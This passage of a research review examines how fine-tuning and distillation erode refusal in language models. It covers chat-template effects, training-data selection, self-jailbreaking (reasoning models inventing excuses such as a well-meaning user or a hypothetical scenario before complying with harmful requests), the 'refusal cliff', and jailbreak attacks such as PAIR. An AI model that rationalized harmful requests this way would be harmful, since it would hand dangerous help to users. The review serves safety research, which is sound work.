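Earlier work also found that a match between training and test formats matters. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K math problems. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 400 direct harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the worst of five scores. With a plain template for both training and testing, ASR rose from 11.75% to 40.08%. With a basic chat template for both, it rose from 2.75% to 11.00%, so chat markers are not especially harmful in themselves.

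Non-chat training could also look safer simply because less of what the student learns carries over to the chat format. The non-chat Gemma and Qwen students gained only 16% and 23% as much ROUGE-L as the chat students. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the non-chat LLaMA student had a lower ROUGE-L than the student trained by SFT in chat format, but a higher ASR on HarmBench. Their argument depends on the same unusual LLaMA result.

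Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence that changing the format can protect refusal while keeping what the model learned. Training in the plain format and testing in the chat format kept 89% of the gain in mathematics accuracy but only 62% of the rise in attack success rate (ASR).

A safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful answers, made a larger difference. When Lyu and colleagues used this prompt in both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from zero to 18.08%. When they trained the model with the basic chat template and added the safety prompt only for testing, ASR was 1.08%, and mathematics accuracy was 30.0% instead of 33.5%.

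These results fit the idea that a model learns to comply whenever it sees cues from its training. After training on thousands of examples in which a helpful answer comes after a safety prompt, the prompt may no longer signal caution. But ordinary forgetting could produce the same pattern, since any change learned in one format may be strongest in that format.

A change of format between training and testing also doesn't always protect refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 34.08% when trained in the chat format and tested in the plain one. Budathoki and colleagues' chat-trained students refused less when tested without the chat template, and Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 51.59 points higher than its starting model's. Most starting models already refused less reliably without the template, perhaps because their safety training had used it.

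No single part of the template explains the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that identify the speaker, the gap in HarmBench attack success rate between the chat-trained LLaMA student and its starting model shrank from 27.57 points to 2.44. For Gemma, the gap stayed at about 8 points. They also measured a larger change in the refusal direction after chat training.

### Closeness to refusal

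Harmless examples in the same format can weaken refusal by different amounts depending on their content. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports that training GPT-3.5 on a selected harmless subset raised its attack success rate from below 20% to above 70%, a larger increase than from training on an equal number of explicitly harmful examples.

But refusal can weaken even without especially damaging examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly chosen examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to about 75%. They then used two existing methods to each pick the 100 examples least likely to weaken refusal. After training on those, the ASR was still 52.7% with one method and 66.7% with the other.

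*DataShield* reports a more favorable result for its ranking, which uses internal signs of compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 examples it ranked least dangerous were at least as safe as their starting models. A better ranking may explain this result, but the strength of the training may also matter. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, and the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The large drop suggests the training disrupted much more than refusal.

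With LoRA, training on 100 examples left the attack success rate (ASR) at 2.4% and the MMLU score almost unchanged. With 5,000 examples, the ASR rose to 44.8%. Budathoki and colleagues used only LoRA, so their results may understate how much refusal weakens when all of a student's weights are trained.

How close an example is to a refusal also seems to matter when a student learns from a teacher's answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three students on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts. A judge model classed 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as boundary answers, which are safe but discuss sensitive material in detail. After this training, the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against Gemma-2-2B-IT rose from 5.0% to 21.6%.

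Removing the boundary answers reduced or reversed the loss of safety. This supports the idea that examples close to refusal weaken safety more, but removing them also raised the share of plain refusals in the training set. A fairer test would keep the number of refusals constant and replace the boundary answers with ordinary harmless ones. The prompts were much closer to harmful requests than those in a typical mathematics or coding set.

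### Similarity to the safety data

Harmless data may also weaken refusal more when they resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by safety-training versions of Llama-2-7B on different subsets of a pool of harmful prompts with safe answers. Each subset contained the 5,000 examples most similar to the later training data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They measured similarity from a model's internal activations.

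After further training on Alpaca, the high-similarity version gave unsafe answers 44.67% of the time, compared with 41.33% for the random version and 39.67% for the low-similarity version. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random version gave the most unsafe answers, at 56.33%, compared with 48.33% for high similarity and 45.33% for low similarity, so more similarity didn't always mean more damage.

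Without an added defense, the largest gap between high-similarity and low-similarity models was in Llama-2-13B. After training on dialogue summaries, the high-similarity models' rate of unsafe answers was 10.33 percentage points higher. But before that training, their rate already averaged 16.67%, compared with 10.33% for the low-similarity models. Subtracting that initial gap leaves a difference of about four points. Similarity probably matters somewhat, but even the low-similarity models became much less safe.

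*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) disputes the importance of similarity, arguing that the damage depends on the task in ways that dataset overlap does not predict. The differences Hsiung and colleagues found are small enough to leave room for this view. They also measured overall resemblance to the safety examples, which differs from how likely a model is to refuse a particular harmless request.

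### Mathematics and code

Most mathematics and coding problems are very different from anything a model would refuse, so under the simplified model they should teach little compliance. Budathoki and colleagues didn't test such data. The closest evidence comes from ordinary SFT on GSM8K, where the measured loss of safety depends heavily on the test prompts. Using the basic chat template, Lyu and colleagues found that this training barely changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on the AdvBench benchmark, from 0.19% to 0.26%, but raised it by more than eight percentage points on their 400 harder requests. Qi and colleagues may therefore have found only a small GSM8K effect partly because of the test prompts they chose.

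Training also weakened refusal more on test prompts that resembled the training data. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that begin like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. After training on GSM8K with the basic chat template, the model's ASR on these prompts rose from 4% to 22%, a larger increase than on the direct requests. This fits the simplified model, in which training increases compliance most on prompts that share features with the training examples.

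Other datasets had very different effects on the same model. Training on OpenOrca, a broad set of tasks answered by GPT models, raised the ASR on the direct requests from 2.75% to 36.25%. After training on medical conversations from ChatDoctor, the ASR was 3.05%, slightly below its starting value of 4.50%. The effect of mathematics data falls between these two, but the datasets differ in size and style as well as subject, and the OpenOrca result comes from a single run.

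*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on either GSM8K or code raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared mathematics and code with other data in the Tulu 3 training set. For each of its 939,343 examples, they estimated how closely the resulting weight update would resemble the update from training on unsafe answers, and they removed the 20% that matched most closely. This removed 7.9% of NuminaMath (worked mathematics solutions), 19.4% of a set modeled on GSM8K, and 17.3% of CodeAlpaca (coding), compared with 31.9% of No Robots (general instructions).

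Removing these examples made the trained models safer. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 37.0% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B trained on the filtered data, compared with 47.7% when it was trained on the full set and 52.0% when a random 20% was removed. The researchers tested only jailbreaks, so the effect on plain harmful requests may differ.

The score is also an imperfect guide to which examples are dangerous. It flagged about 40% of the examples in two datasets built for safety training, including some plain refusals, so it may partly reflect how sensitive a topic is.

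In the mathematics and coding data, the method removed simple arithmetic word problems and short programming tasks more often than problems that required algebra or modeling. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are only suggestive.

s1.1-32B lost much of its refusal after training on long reasoning traces, which should be among the safer kinds of training data if directness were the main problem. Ren and colleagues also found that mathematics data did much more damage with traces than without. Both versions of their data taught the models to comply with the same requests, so compliance learned from harmless examples cannot explain the difference.

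## Reasoning that talks itself into compliance

If training on mathematics data harms safety more when the data include reasoning traces, something in the reasoning itself may weaken refusal. The most direct explanation proposed is self-jailbreaking, in which the model generates its own justification for answering a harmful request.

Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbor's private email. A self-jailbreaking model might write that this is illegal, then add a reason to help that the user never mentioned. It might reason that the user could be checking the security of their own account, that the question is hypothetical, or that an answer would teach people to protect themselves.

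Yong and Bach sorted 100 such traces from five models into six types of excuse. The most common were that the user meant well, that the situation was hypothetical and that helping might lead to a good outcome. The others were an educational purpose, a fictional scenario and a legal exception. In one trace of the last type, s1.1-14B wrote that impersonating the tax authorities could be a felony, then raised the possibility that the user might live in a country with different laws. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which a model first recognizes harmful intent and later overrides that judgment.

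### How often excuses accompany harmful answers

Yong and Bach looked for excuses in the traces that nine reasoning models wrote for the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included the three s1.1 students, two R1 students and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. They used GPT-5 to mark the sentences that contained excuses. To check its reliability, the researchers annotated 250 traces by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in all. When GPT-5 flagged a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces that contained an excuse.

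Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the successful harmful answers followed a reasoning trace with at least one excuse. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach take this as evidence that the students had not simply forgotten their safety training. The students could also classify such requests as unsafe when asked.

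The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions given to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalizing a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. Traces that didn't show this understanding were therefore less likely to be flagged. The figure describes the flagged traces and may not hold for the students' other harmful answers.

Yong and Bach's headline rates also cover only excuses that came before unsafe answers. To tell whether excuses predict compliance, one would need to know how often they come before refusals too. The one available figure comes from a version of s1.1-7B that the researchers retrained with a few safety examples. That model refused nearly all harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe responses had an excuse in the trace, so an excuse evidently doesn't always lead to compliance.

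### Replacing one sentence

To examine how an excuse affects the model internally, Yong and Bach used two directions in its activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. They derived both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model of s1.1-7B. For compliance, they gave Qwen 100 questions from XSTest with instructions either to always help or to always decline. They kept the responses that followed the instructions and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For perceived harm, they instead instructed Qwen to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe.

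They then scored the activation $h_l$ at layer $l$ by its projection onto the direction $v_l$:

$$s_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one vector. A higher score means that the activation contains more of the compliance or perceived-harm direction.

s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than Qwen at the last token of a harmful prompt, before the reasoning trace began. Yong and Bach conclude that reasoning training made the model more compliant, and that excuses in the trace then reduce the perceived harm enough for it to answer the prompt. The initial increase in compliance resembles the explanation that models learn to comply from harmless examples, so excuses are only part of the cause in Yong and Bach's account.

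Their main causal test used 102 hand-annotated excuses. When s1.1-7B wrote one, they paused the trace, kept everything before that sentence the same, and regenerated the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. They then compared how much the original and the replacement each changed the two scores.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse, all types | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
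| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hypothetical situation | +4.4 ± 0.9 | −3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Educational purpose | +3.5 ± 0.7 | −3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Good outcome | +3.2 ± 0.8 | −3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Fictional scenario | +2.9 ± 1.0 | −3.0 ± 0.6 |
| Benign user | +2.8 ± 0.7 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Legal exception | +2.6 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 0.3 |

Excuses raised compliance and lowered perceived harm, while the replacement sentences had almost no effect on either. The prompt and the earlier reasoning were identical, so the difference must come from the sentence itself. All six types of excuse had this effect, though speculation about legal exceptions lowered perceived harm the least.

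However, the experiment measured internal scores, not final answers. A sentence such as "maybe the user is a student" makes a request sound more innocent, so perceived harm should fall there even if the model was already going to comply. A stronger test would run both versions of the trace to the end and compare how often the model refused.

The level of the perceived-harm score also depends on how the researchers derive the direction. Harmful prompts scored as safe in both models when the direction came from activations on Qwen's responses, but as harmful when it came from activations on the prompts. In the trace that Yong and Bach examined closely, perceived harm dropped at the excuses with either method, so changes in the score are more trustworthy than its level.

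Two other experiments did measure answers. In the first, Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction to s1.1-7B's activations just after an excuse. The model refused more often as they increased the strength of the addition, so it can still be made to refuse after an excuse. But the same intervention might also produce refusals in traces without excuses, so this result does not establish that the excuse caused the compliance.

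In the second experiment, they appended excuses from s1.1-7B's traces to the harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose for Qwen2.5-7B, the student's starting model, and for safety-trained models from the Gemma and Llama families. The starting model was therefore already susceptible to these excuses, and reasoning training may have produced a student that generates them itself. The comparison is imperfect because an excuse in the prompt looks like a statement from the user, and false statements of purpose are a standard jailbreak.

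### Copied excuses or a learned way of deliberating

A student could learn this behavior by copying excuses from its teacher's traces. It could also learn a general habit of open-ended deliberation, then produce its own excuses when it receives a harmful request. Developers could filter excuses out of the training data, but they could not filter out the habit without removing much of the reasoning.

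Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for wording typical of such excuses, including "maybe the user", "hypothetical", "fiction", "education" and "curious", and found none. The search could have missed excuses worded differently, but a teacher model would have almost no reason to write any when answering the set's 1,000 mathematics, science and puzzle questions. It is therefore unlikely that s1.1 copied its excuses from the training data.

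The traces in such a set contain plenty of deliberation, in which a reasoning model proposes a reading of the problem, doubts it and tries another. When a puzzle is ambiguous, it helps to guess what the questioner meant and settle on a reading that allows an answer. Applied to a harmful request, the same habit could lead the student to a reading that lets it help. This plausibly explains how the excuses arise, but nobody has linked them to particular training examples. Yong and Bach suggest doing so with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output.

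Yong and Bach found excuses in both of the models they list as trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model has no teacher to copy. Neither result shows clearly that excuses can arise without a teacher. Nemotron was built on an R1 student and could have inherited them. UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL came from the Qwen3 family, whose released models already write reasoning traces.

The evidence for copying is stronger when the training data include harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried to make R1 students safer by training them on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses, and used a safety classifier to select 1,000 whose traces and answers both looked safe. Before this training, PAIR, an automated attack that keeps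 rewriting a prompt until the target complies, succeeded on 66% of the harmful questions put to the 7B student. Afterwards, it still succeeded on 54%.

They found five risky patterns in R1's traces:

- **Lack of safety awareness.** The trace never mentions that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation.** The trace weighs whether to provide the harmful content itself.
- **Weak vacillation.** The trace rejects the harmful content but considers going along with its framing, such as a persona that the jailbreak prompt asks for.
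- **Harmful additions.** The trace gives away useful details while discussing the danger.
- **Inconsistency.** The final answer contradicts the conclusion of the trace.

The safety classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 0.33 to 0.66. To see which patterns mattered, the researchers trained the 7B student on different sets of 250 responses. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not lower the ASR, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%. The student had apparently learned this vacillation from its teacher, even though it trained only on examples classified as safe.

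Next, they told R1 to refuse harmful requests at once, without looking for other ways to fulfill them. PAIR's average success rate across four models was 13% after training on these responses, compared with 63% after training on R1's default ones. The new traces still listed innocent explanations, such as a user who was merely curious, but these rarely changed the decision. Much shorter traces from GPT-4o worked about as well. The damage therefore seems to come from reasoning that leaves the decision open, rather than from any mention of an innocent motive.

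These experiments show that students can copy a teacher's indecision, but they do not explain s1.1's self-jailbreaking. The jailbreak templates contained real personas and scenarios for R1 to hesitate over, whereas a self-jailbreaking model invents its own context. Copying is more plausible for students trained on broad mixtures that include unfiltered chat prompts.

### Turning the reasoning off

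If excuses in a student's reasoning cause its harmful answers, it should refuse again when it cannot reason. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six R1 students without retraining them. The first condition inserted an empty trace, so the model had to answer immediately. The second inserted a single sentence: "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much." The third forced the model to keep reasoning by preventing it from ending the trace, up to ten times or 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT.

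| Student | Usual trace | Empty trace | One sentence | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

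When the students' reasoning trace was left empty, nearly all their responses were safe. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, 89% to 99% of their responses were safe, compared with 49% to 67% when they reasoned normally. Yong and Bach attribute the improvement to the students having no reasoning with which to justify complying.

However, part of the improvement comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so an output with a dangerous trace counted as unsafe even if the answer was a refusal. When they scored the two separately, 22.4% of the StrongREJECT outputs, pooled across the six students and R1, had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. An empty trace removes these cases automatically. But 36.5% of the answers were unsafe, and nearly all of those must also have become safe.

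The scoring matters most for the 70B student, the only one of the six that clearly started from a safety-trained model. It went from 55.3% to 99.7% safe. But Zhao and colleagues, who judged only its answers, had found that it refused 89.2% of the StrongREJECT prompts with its usual reasoning. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore be in its reasoning traces rather than its answers.

The smaller students are a different case. The 7B student apparently started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often gave harmful answers in Cho and colleagues' tests. With an empty trace, the student was almost perfectly safe, so turning off its reasoning did not just restore its behavior from before distillation. It must have learned to refuse from DeepSeek's training data, perhaps from the general conversations in the set, and its reasoning then interfered with those refusals. For this student, the experiment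 is good evidence that reasoning can override refusal, but poor evidence about how distillation damages existing refusal behavior.

The one-sentence condition helps separate self-jailbreaking from the first-token explanation. The inserted sentence begins with "Okay", the usual opening of an R1 student, and even introduces an answer. Five of the six students still responded safely at least 94% of the time on StrongREJECT, so "Okay" alone does not make them comply. The protection was weaker against disguised requests, where the 7B student's safe-response rate rose only from 49.6% to 64.0%.

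Extended reasoning also made the students safer on StrongREJECT, though skipping reasoning helped more. Longer traces should have done more harm if each added sentence were only another chance to find an excuse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text lets a model reflect on its earlier mistakes.

Students do not always stop reasoning when researchers train them to. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained models to write an empty trace followed by a stock refusal. Qwen3-14B's average attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, but the 7B R1 student's stayed at 63.3%. When a model trained this way did not detect that a request was harmful, it could still write a full trace and then comply. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by inserting the empty trace themselves.

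Models with a built-in switch for reasoning give less consistent results. In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-4B declined to recommend a reckless stock-trading strategy when reasoning was off but began working on one when it was on. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but made the mid-sized ones safer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared 32 answers per prompt with and without reasoning in each of four models. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant overall, with both harmless and harmful requests, while it made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

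These switches are also imperfect. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that turning reasoning off in Qwen3 models only partly suppresses it, which would make the two modes look more alike than they should. Even so, the small differences between the modes suggest that the dramatic results for R1 students do not apply to every reasoning model.

### When the outcome is settled

An excuse in the reasoning trace can affect whether the model complies only if that decision is still open when the excuse appears. To test how much the answer depends on the trace, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. For the 8B R1 student, the average standard deviation was 0.212 among all the answers to a prompt, but 0.108 among answers that followed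 the same trace. For the 7B R1 student, it fell from 0.230 to 0.118. Different traces therefore lead to different decisions, although the modest averages indicate that many prompts get much the same result every time.

To find where in the trace the decision forms, the researchers selected 32 prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on which trace the model wrote. They kept the first sentence of a trace and generated ten new continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In the 8B student, variation in the outcome fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, it declined gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student the form of deliberation without its full function, but they note that the two models also differ in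 size.

In their examples, the opening sentences that determine whether a student complies contain no excuses for complying. For a request to build a hoax website, both R1 students refused in all 15 continuations when the trace began by stating that the user was asking for one. When it began "Okay, so I need to create a hoax website", the average compliance score was 0.60 for the 8B student and 1.00 for the 7B student. The openings for other prompts also suggest that a student tends to refuse after describing the request as something another person wants, and to comply after treating it as its own task. There are exceptions, including an opening about "trying to help this user" that led only to refusals.

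Several of the self-jailbreaking traces that Yong and Bach print begin this way, with "I need to" followed by the harmful request, and the excuse comes later. By contrast, their example of a refusal from the retrained s1.1-7B begins with "the user is asking". In the self-jailbreaking traces, the first sentence may have largely decided the outcome, with the excuse justifying it. In a mathematics trace, the model naturally takes on the problem as a task to solve, so distillation could teach this kind of opening without any harmful examples. Researchers could test this idea by rewriting only the first sentence of s1.1's traces and counting the excuses and the harmful answers that follow.

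Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of the trace, and it predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would refuse. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. The signal became strong near the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

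Ri and colleagues also cut traces short at different points and generated eight answers from each partial trace. If a fraction $q$ of those answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% agree. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace, and they conclude that later reasoning seldom changes the result. But this measure alone shows only that answers from the same partial trace agree. Disagreement would be low at both points even if the answers were all refusals at 20% and all harmful at 100%.

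In a more direct, sentence-level test, they looked for places where a trace switched from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse, and sampled 100 answers from the text before and after each switch. About 74% of the switches happened when at least 95% of the answers were already refusals or at least 95% already complied. An excuse is often a switch of this kind, so many excuses probably have little effect on the answer. But about a quarter of the switches happened while the answer was still undecided. The four models were also trained very differently from s1.1, and excuses may matter more in a student that learned to reason from 1,000 examples with no safety content.

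### Harmful answers without an excuse

Even if every excuse caused the harmful answer that followed it, self-jailbreaking would explain only part of the loss of safety, as Yong and Bach acknowledge. Their reasoning models had attack success rates of at least 60%, and GPT-5 detected an excuse before at most 60% of the harmful answers. At least 24% of the prompts therefore led to a harmful answer with no detected excuse. For s1.1-7B, which had an attack success rate of 80.2%, the figure is at least 32%. Its starting model had a rate below 5%, so even without the harmful answers that followed an excuse, the student would be far less safe than before training.

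GPT-5 missed too few excuses in the validation sample to explain this gap. The 500-token limit on traces could have cut off some excuses, but an excuse the model never wrote could not have influenced its answer. More likely, many traces start directly on the task, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples do.

*HarmThoughts* (2026) provides data for studying those cases. It labels each sentence by its role in moving a trace toward or away from harmful compliance, and draws on 1,565 harmful and 452 partially harmful traces from OpenThinker-7B, two R1 students and QwQ-32B. For 201 of the requests, it includes traces from more than one model, so researchers could compare how different students arrive at a harmful answer to the same request. The collection leaves out safe traces, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often the same steps end in a refusal.

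Self-jailbreaking also cannot explain safety losses in students that write no reasoning. Budathoki and colleagues' chat-trained students became less safe after learning only from direct answers, as did Ren and colleagues' models when the mathematics data contained only final solutions. These losses must have another cause, which may also affect students that do reason.

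## Whether the internal refusal signal is removed or suppressed

If distillation only suppresses a student's internal refusal signal rather than removing it, a small repair might restore refusal. Most experiments have found the signal weakened or overridden, not absent. However, many of these experiments used models fine-tuned without a teacher, or students that probably had no safety training to lose.

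To refuse a request, a model has to represent it as harmful, turn that representation into a signal that favors refusal, and give that signal more weight than its tendency to answer. If distillation removed the signal, harmful requests would no longer produce it, and restoring it would take as much training as teaching refusal to a model that had never learned it. If distillation suppressed the signal, harmful requests would still produce it, but something else in the computation would outweigh it. There are also intermediate cases, such as a signal that forms at half its former strength.

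*RefusalGuard* distinguishes two ways fine-tuning could cause the loss of refusal. Training may move the activations of harmful prompts away from the region of activation space that triggers refusal, or it may change the region itself. If only the activations have moved, the refusal mechanism still works, and pushing them back into the region should restore refusal. Changing the region itself is closer to removing the refusal signal.

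### Measuring the refusal signal

Let $\mu^{\text{harm}}$ and $\mu^{\text{safe}}$ be a model's average activations at one layer over harmful and harmless prompts. The difference-of-means refusal direction is

$$r = \frac{\mu^{\text{harm}}-\mu^{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \mu^{\text{harm}}-\mu^{\text{safe}}\rVert}.$$

Budathoki and colleagues computed this direction separately for each starting model and each student, and then used two measures:

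$$\cos(r_{\text{student}}, r_{\text{start}}) = r_{\text{student}}\cdot r_{\text{start}}, \qquad \Delta = \mu^{\text{harm}}\cdot r-\mu^{\text{safe}}\cdot r.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if distillation left the direction unchanged and 0 if the old and new directions are perpendicular. The projection gap $\Delta$ measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the model's own direction. Because $r$ points from one average to the other, $\Delta$ equals the distance between them, $\lVert \mu^{\text{harm}}-\mu^{\text{safe}}\rVert$. This distance depends on the overall size of a model's activations, so gaps are only comparable within one model family.

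The gap also ignores how widely individual prompts scatter around the averages. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, allow for this by dividing the difference between the average projections by their pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harm}}-m_{\text{safe}}}{s}.$$

None of these measures can detect a shift that affects all prompts equally. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection onto $r$ exceeds 10. Harmful prompts average 15 and harmless ones average 3. If training lowers every projection by 7, the averages become 8 and −4. The direction is the same and the gap between the averages is still 12, but the typical harmful prompt is now below the threshold, so the model answers it.

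A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained one to predict refusal from the activation $h$ at a single token:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

The refusal score is the output of a probe with parameters $w$ and $b$. Training chooses the values that best predict the labels, so the probe may pick up information that the model no longer uses. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's output changes.

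### Recognizing harm without refusing

Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe. The models labeled 95% to 99% of the prompts unsafe, although they gave harmful answers to at least 60% of the same prompts when asked directly.

All of these prompts are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. Adding harmless prompts with alarming wording would test whether the students can tell the difference.

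Even perfect scores would show only that a student can represent harm, not that this representation still produces a signal to refuse. A pretrained model has learned from its training text that theft is illegal, but nobody has trained it to decline requests for help with theft. In Yong and Bach's activation measurements, s1.1-7B was already much more inclined to comply than its starting model before it generated any reasoning, although it could still recognize harm. A classification test therefore cannot settle whether the refusal signal is intact.

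### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues looked for that signal inside reasoning models. They trained their probe on 256 examples, which included refusals of harmful prompts from AdvBench and normal answers from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then computed the refusal score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning trace.

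In the less safe models, including the 7B and 8B R1 students, the score rose and leveled off about as high as in safer models from the same families. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, just before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking had little or none.

The cliff falls on the markers that close the reasoning section, which are nearly identical for every prompt. Yin and colleagues therefore suspected attention heads, which can bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head $k$, they isolated the change $\Delta h_k$ that it alone makes to the activation at the cliff, and scored it with the probe's weights:

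$$s_k = w\cdot\Delta h_k + b.$$

A small fraction of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Setting the outputs of the 3% of heads with the strongest effect to zero brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, the rate was about 32% on JailbreakBench for both students, and on WildJailbreak it was 38.0% for the 7B student and 19.0% for the 8B. Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but Yin and colleagues did not generate answers at that level because disabling so many heads can make a model's output incoherent.

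This is good evidence for suppression in these students, because they refused more often without learning anything new. The tests used harmful prompts, though, so they do not show whether disabling the heads also made the students refuse harmless requests. Yin and colleagues add that a head may serve several purposes and that other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled head.

The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret. Every refusal in the probe's training set answered a harmful prompt, and every normal answer came from an ordinary conversation. The probe may therefore have learned to detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse, in which case the high score would add little to the classification test. The sharp drop in the score at the end of the trace is more informative, since the topic has not changed by then. But the probe was trained only on the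 final token of each sequence, so its scores at other positions are extrapolations. A better training set would contain only harmful prompts, including some that the student refused and some that it answered.

Yang and colleagues found a large drop in the refusal signal of the same two students at the first generated token, where Yin and colleagues' score is still high. The two methods measure different things, since Yang and colleagues projected activations onto vectors taken from Instruct models and averaged over layers. At least one of the methods therefore doesn't directly measure the student's decision.

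The cliff also cannot show how distillation affected existing refusal in these two students, because they apparently started from models without safety training. Taking the same measurements on s1.1 or OpenThinker, and on the models they were trained from, would show whether distillation creates a cliff in a model that already refused reliably.

### The refusal direction after distillation

Budathoki and colleagues' students started from safety-trained models, so each student can be compared directly with its starting model. The last column of the table shows the share of the original gap that remains along the starting model's direction. This is the student's gap multiplied by the cosine similarity, divided by the original gap. The calculation assumes that the gap and the cosine similarity were measured at the same layer.

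| Student | Training format | Cosine similarity | Projection gap, before → after | Separation left along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Chat | 0.53 | 368.78 → 175.60 | 25% |
| Gemma | Non-chat | 0.99 | 368.78 → 355.76 | 96% |
| Qwen | Chat | 0.54 | 118.45 → 83.21 | 38% |
| Qwen | Non-chat | 0.99 | 118.45 → 110.69 | 93% |
| LLaMA | Chat | 0.75 | 20.38 → 18.48 | 68% |
| LLaMA | Non-chat | 0.97 | 20.38 → 20.87 | 99% |

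In every model family, training with the chat template changed the refusal direction and weakened refusal more than training without it. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the damage affects the model's internal representations as well as its wording.

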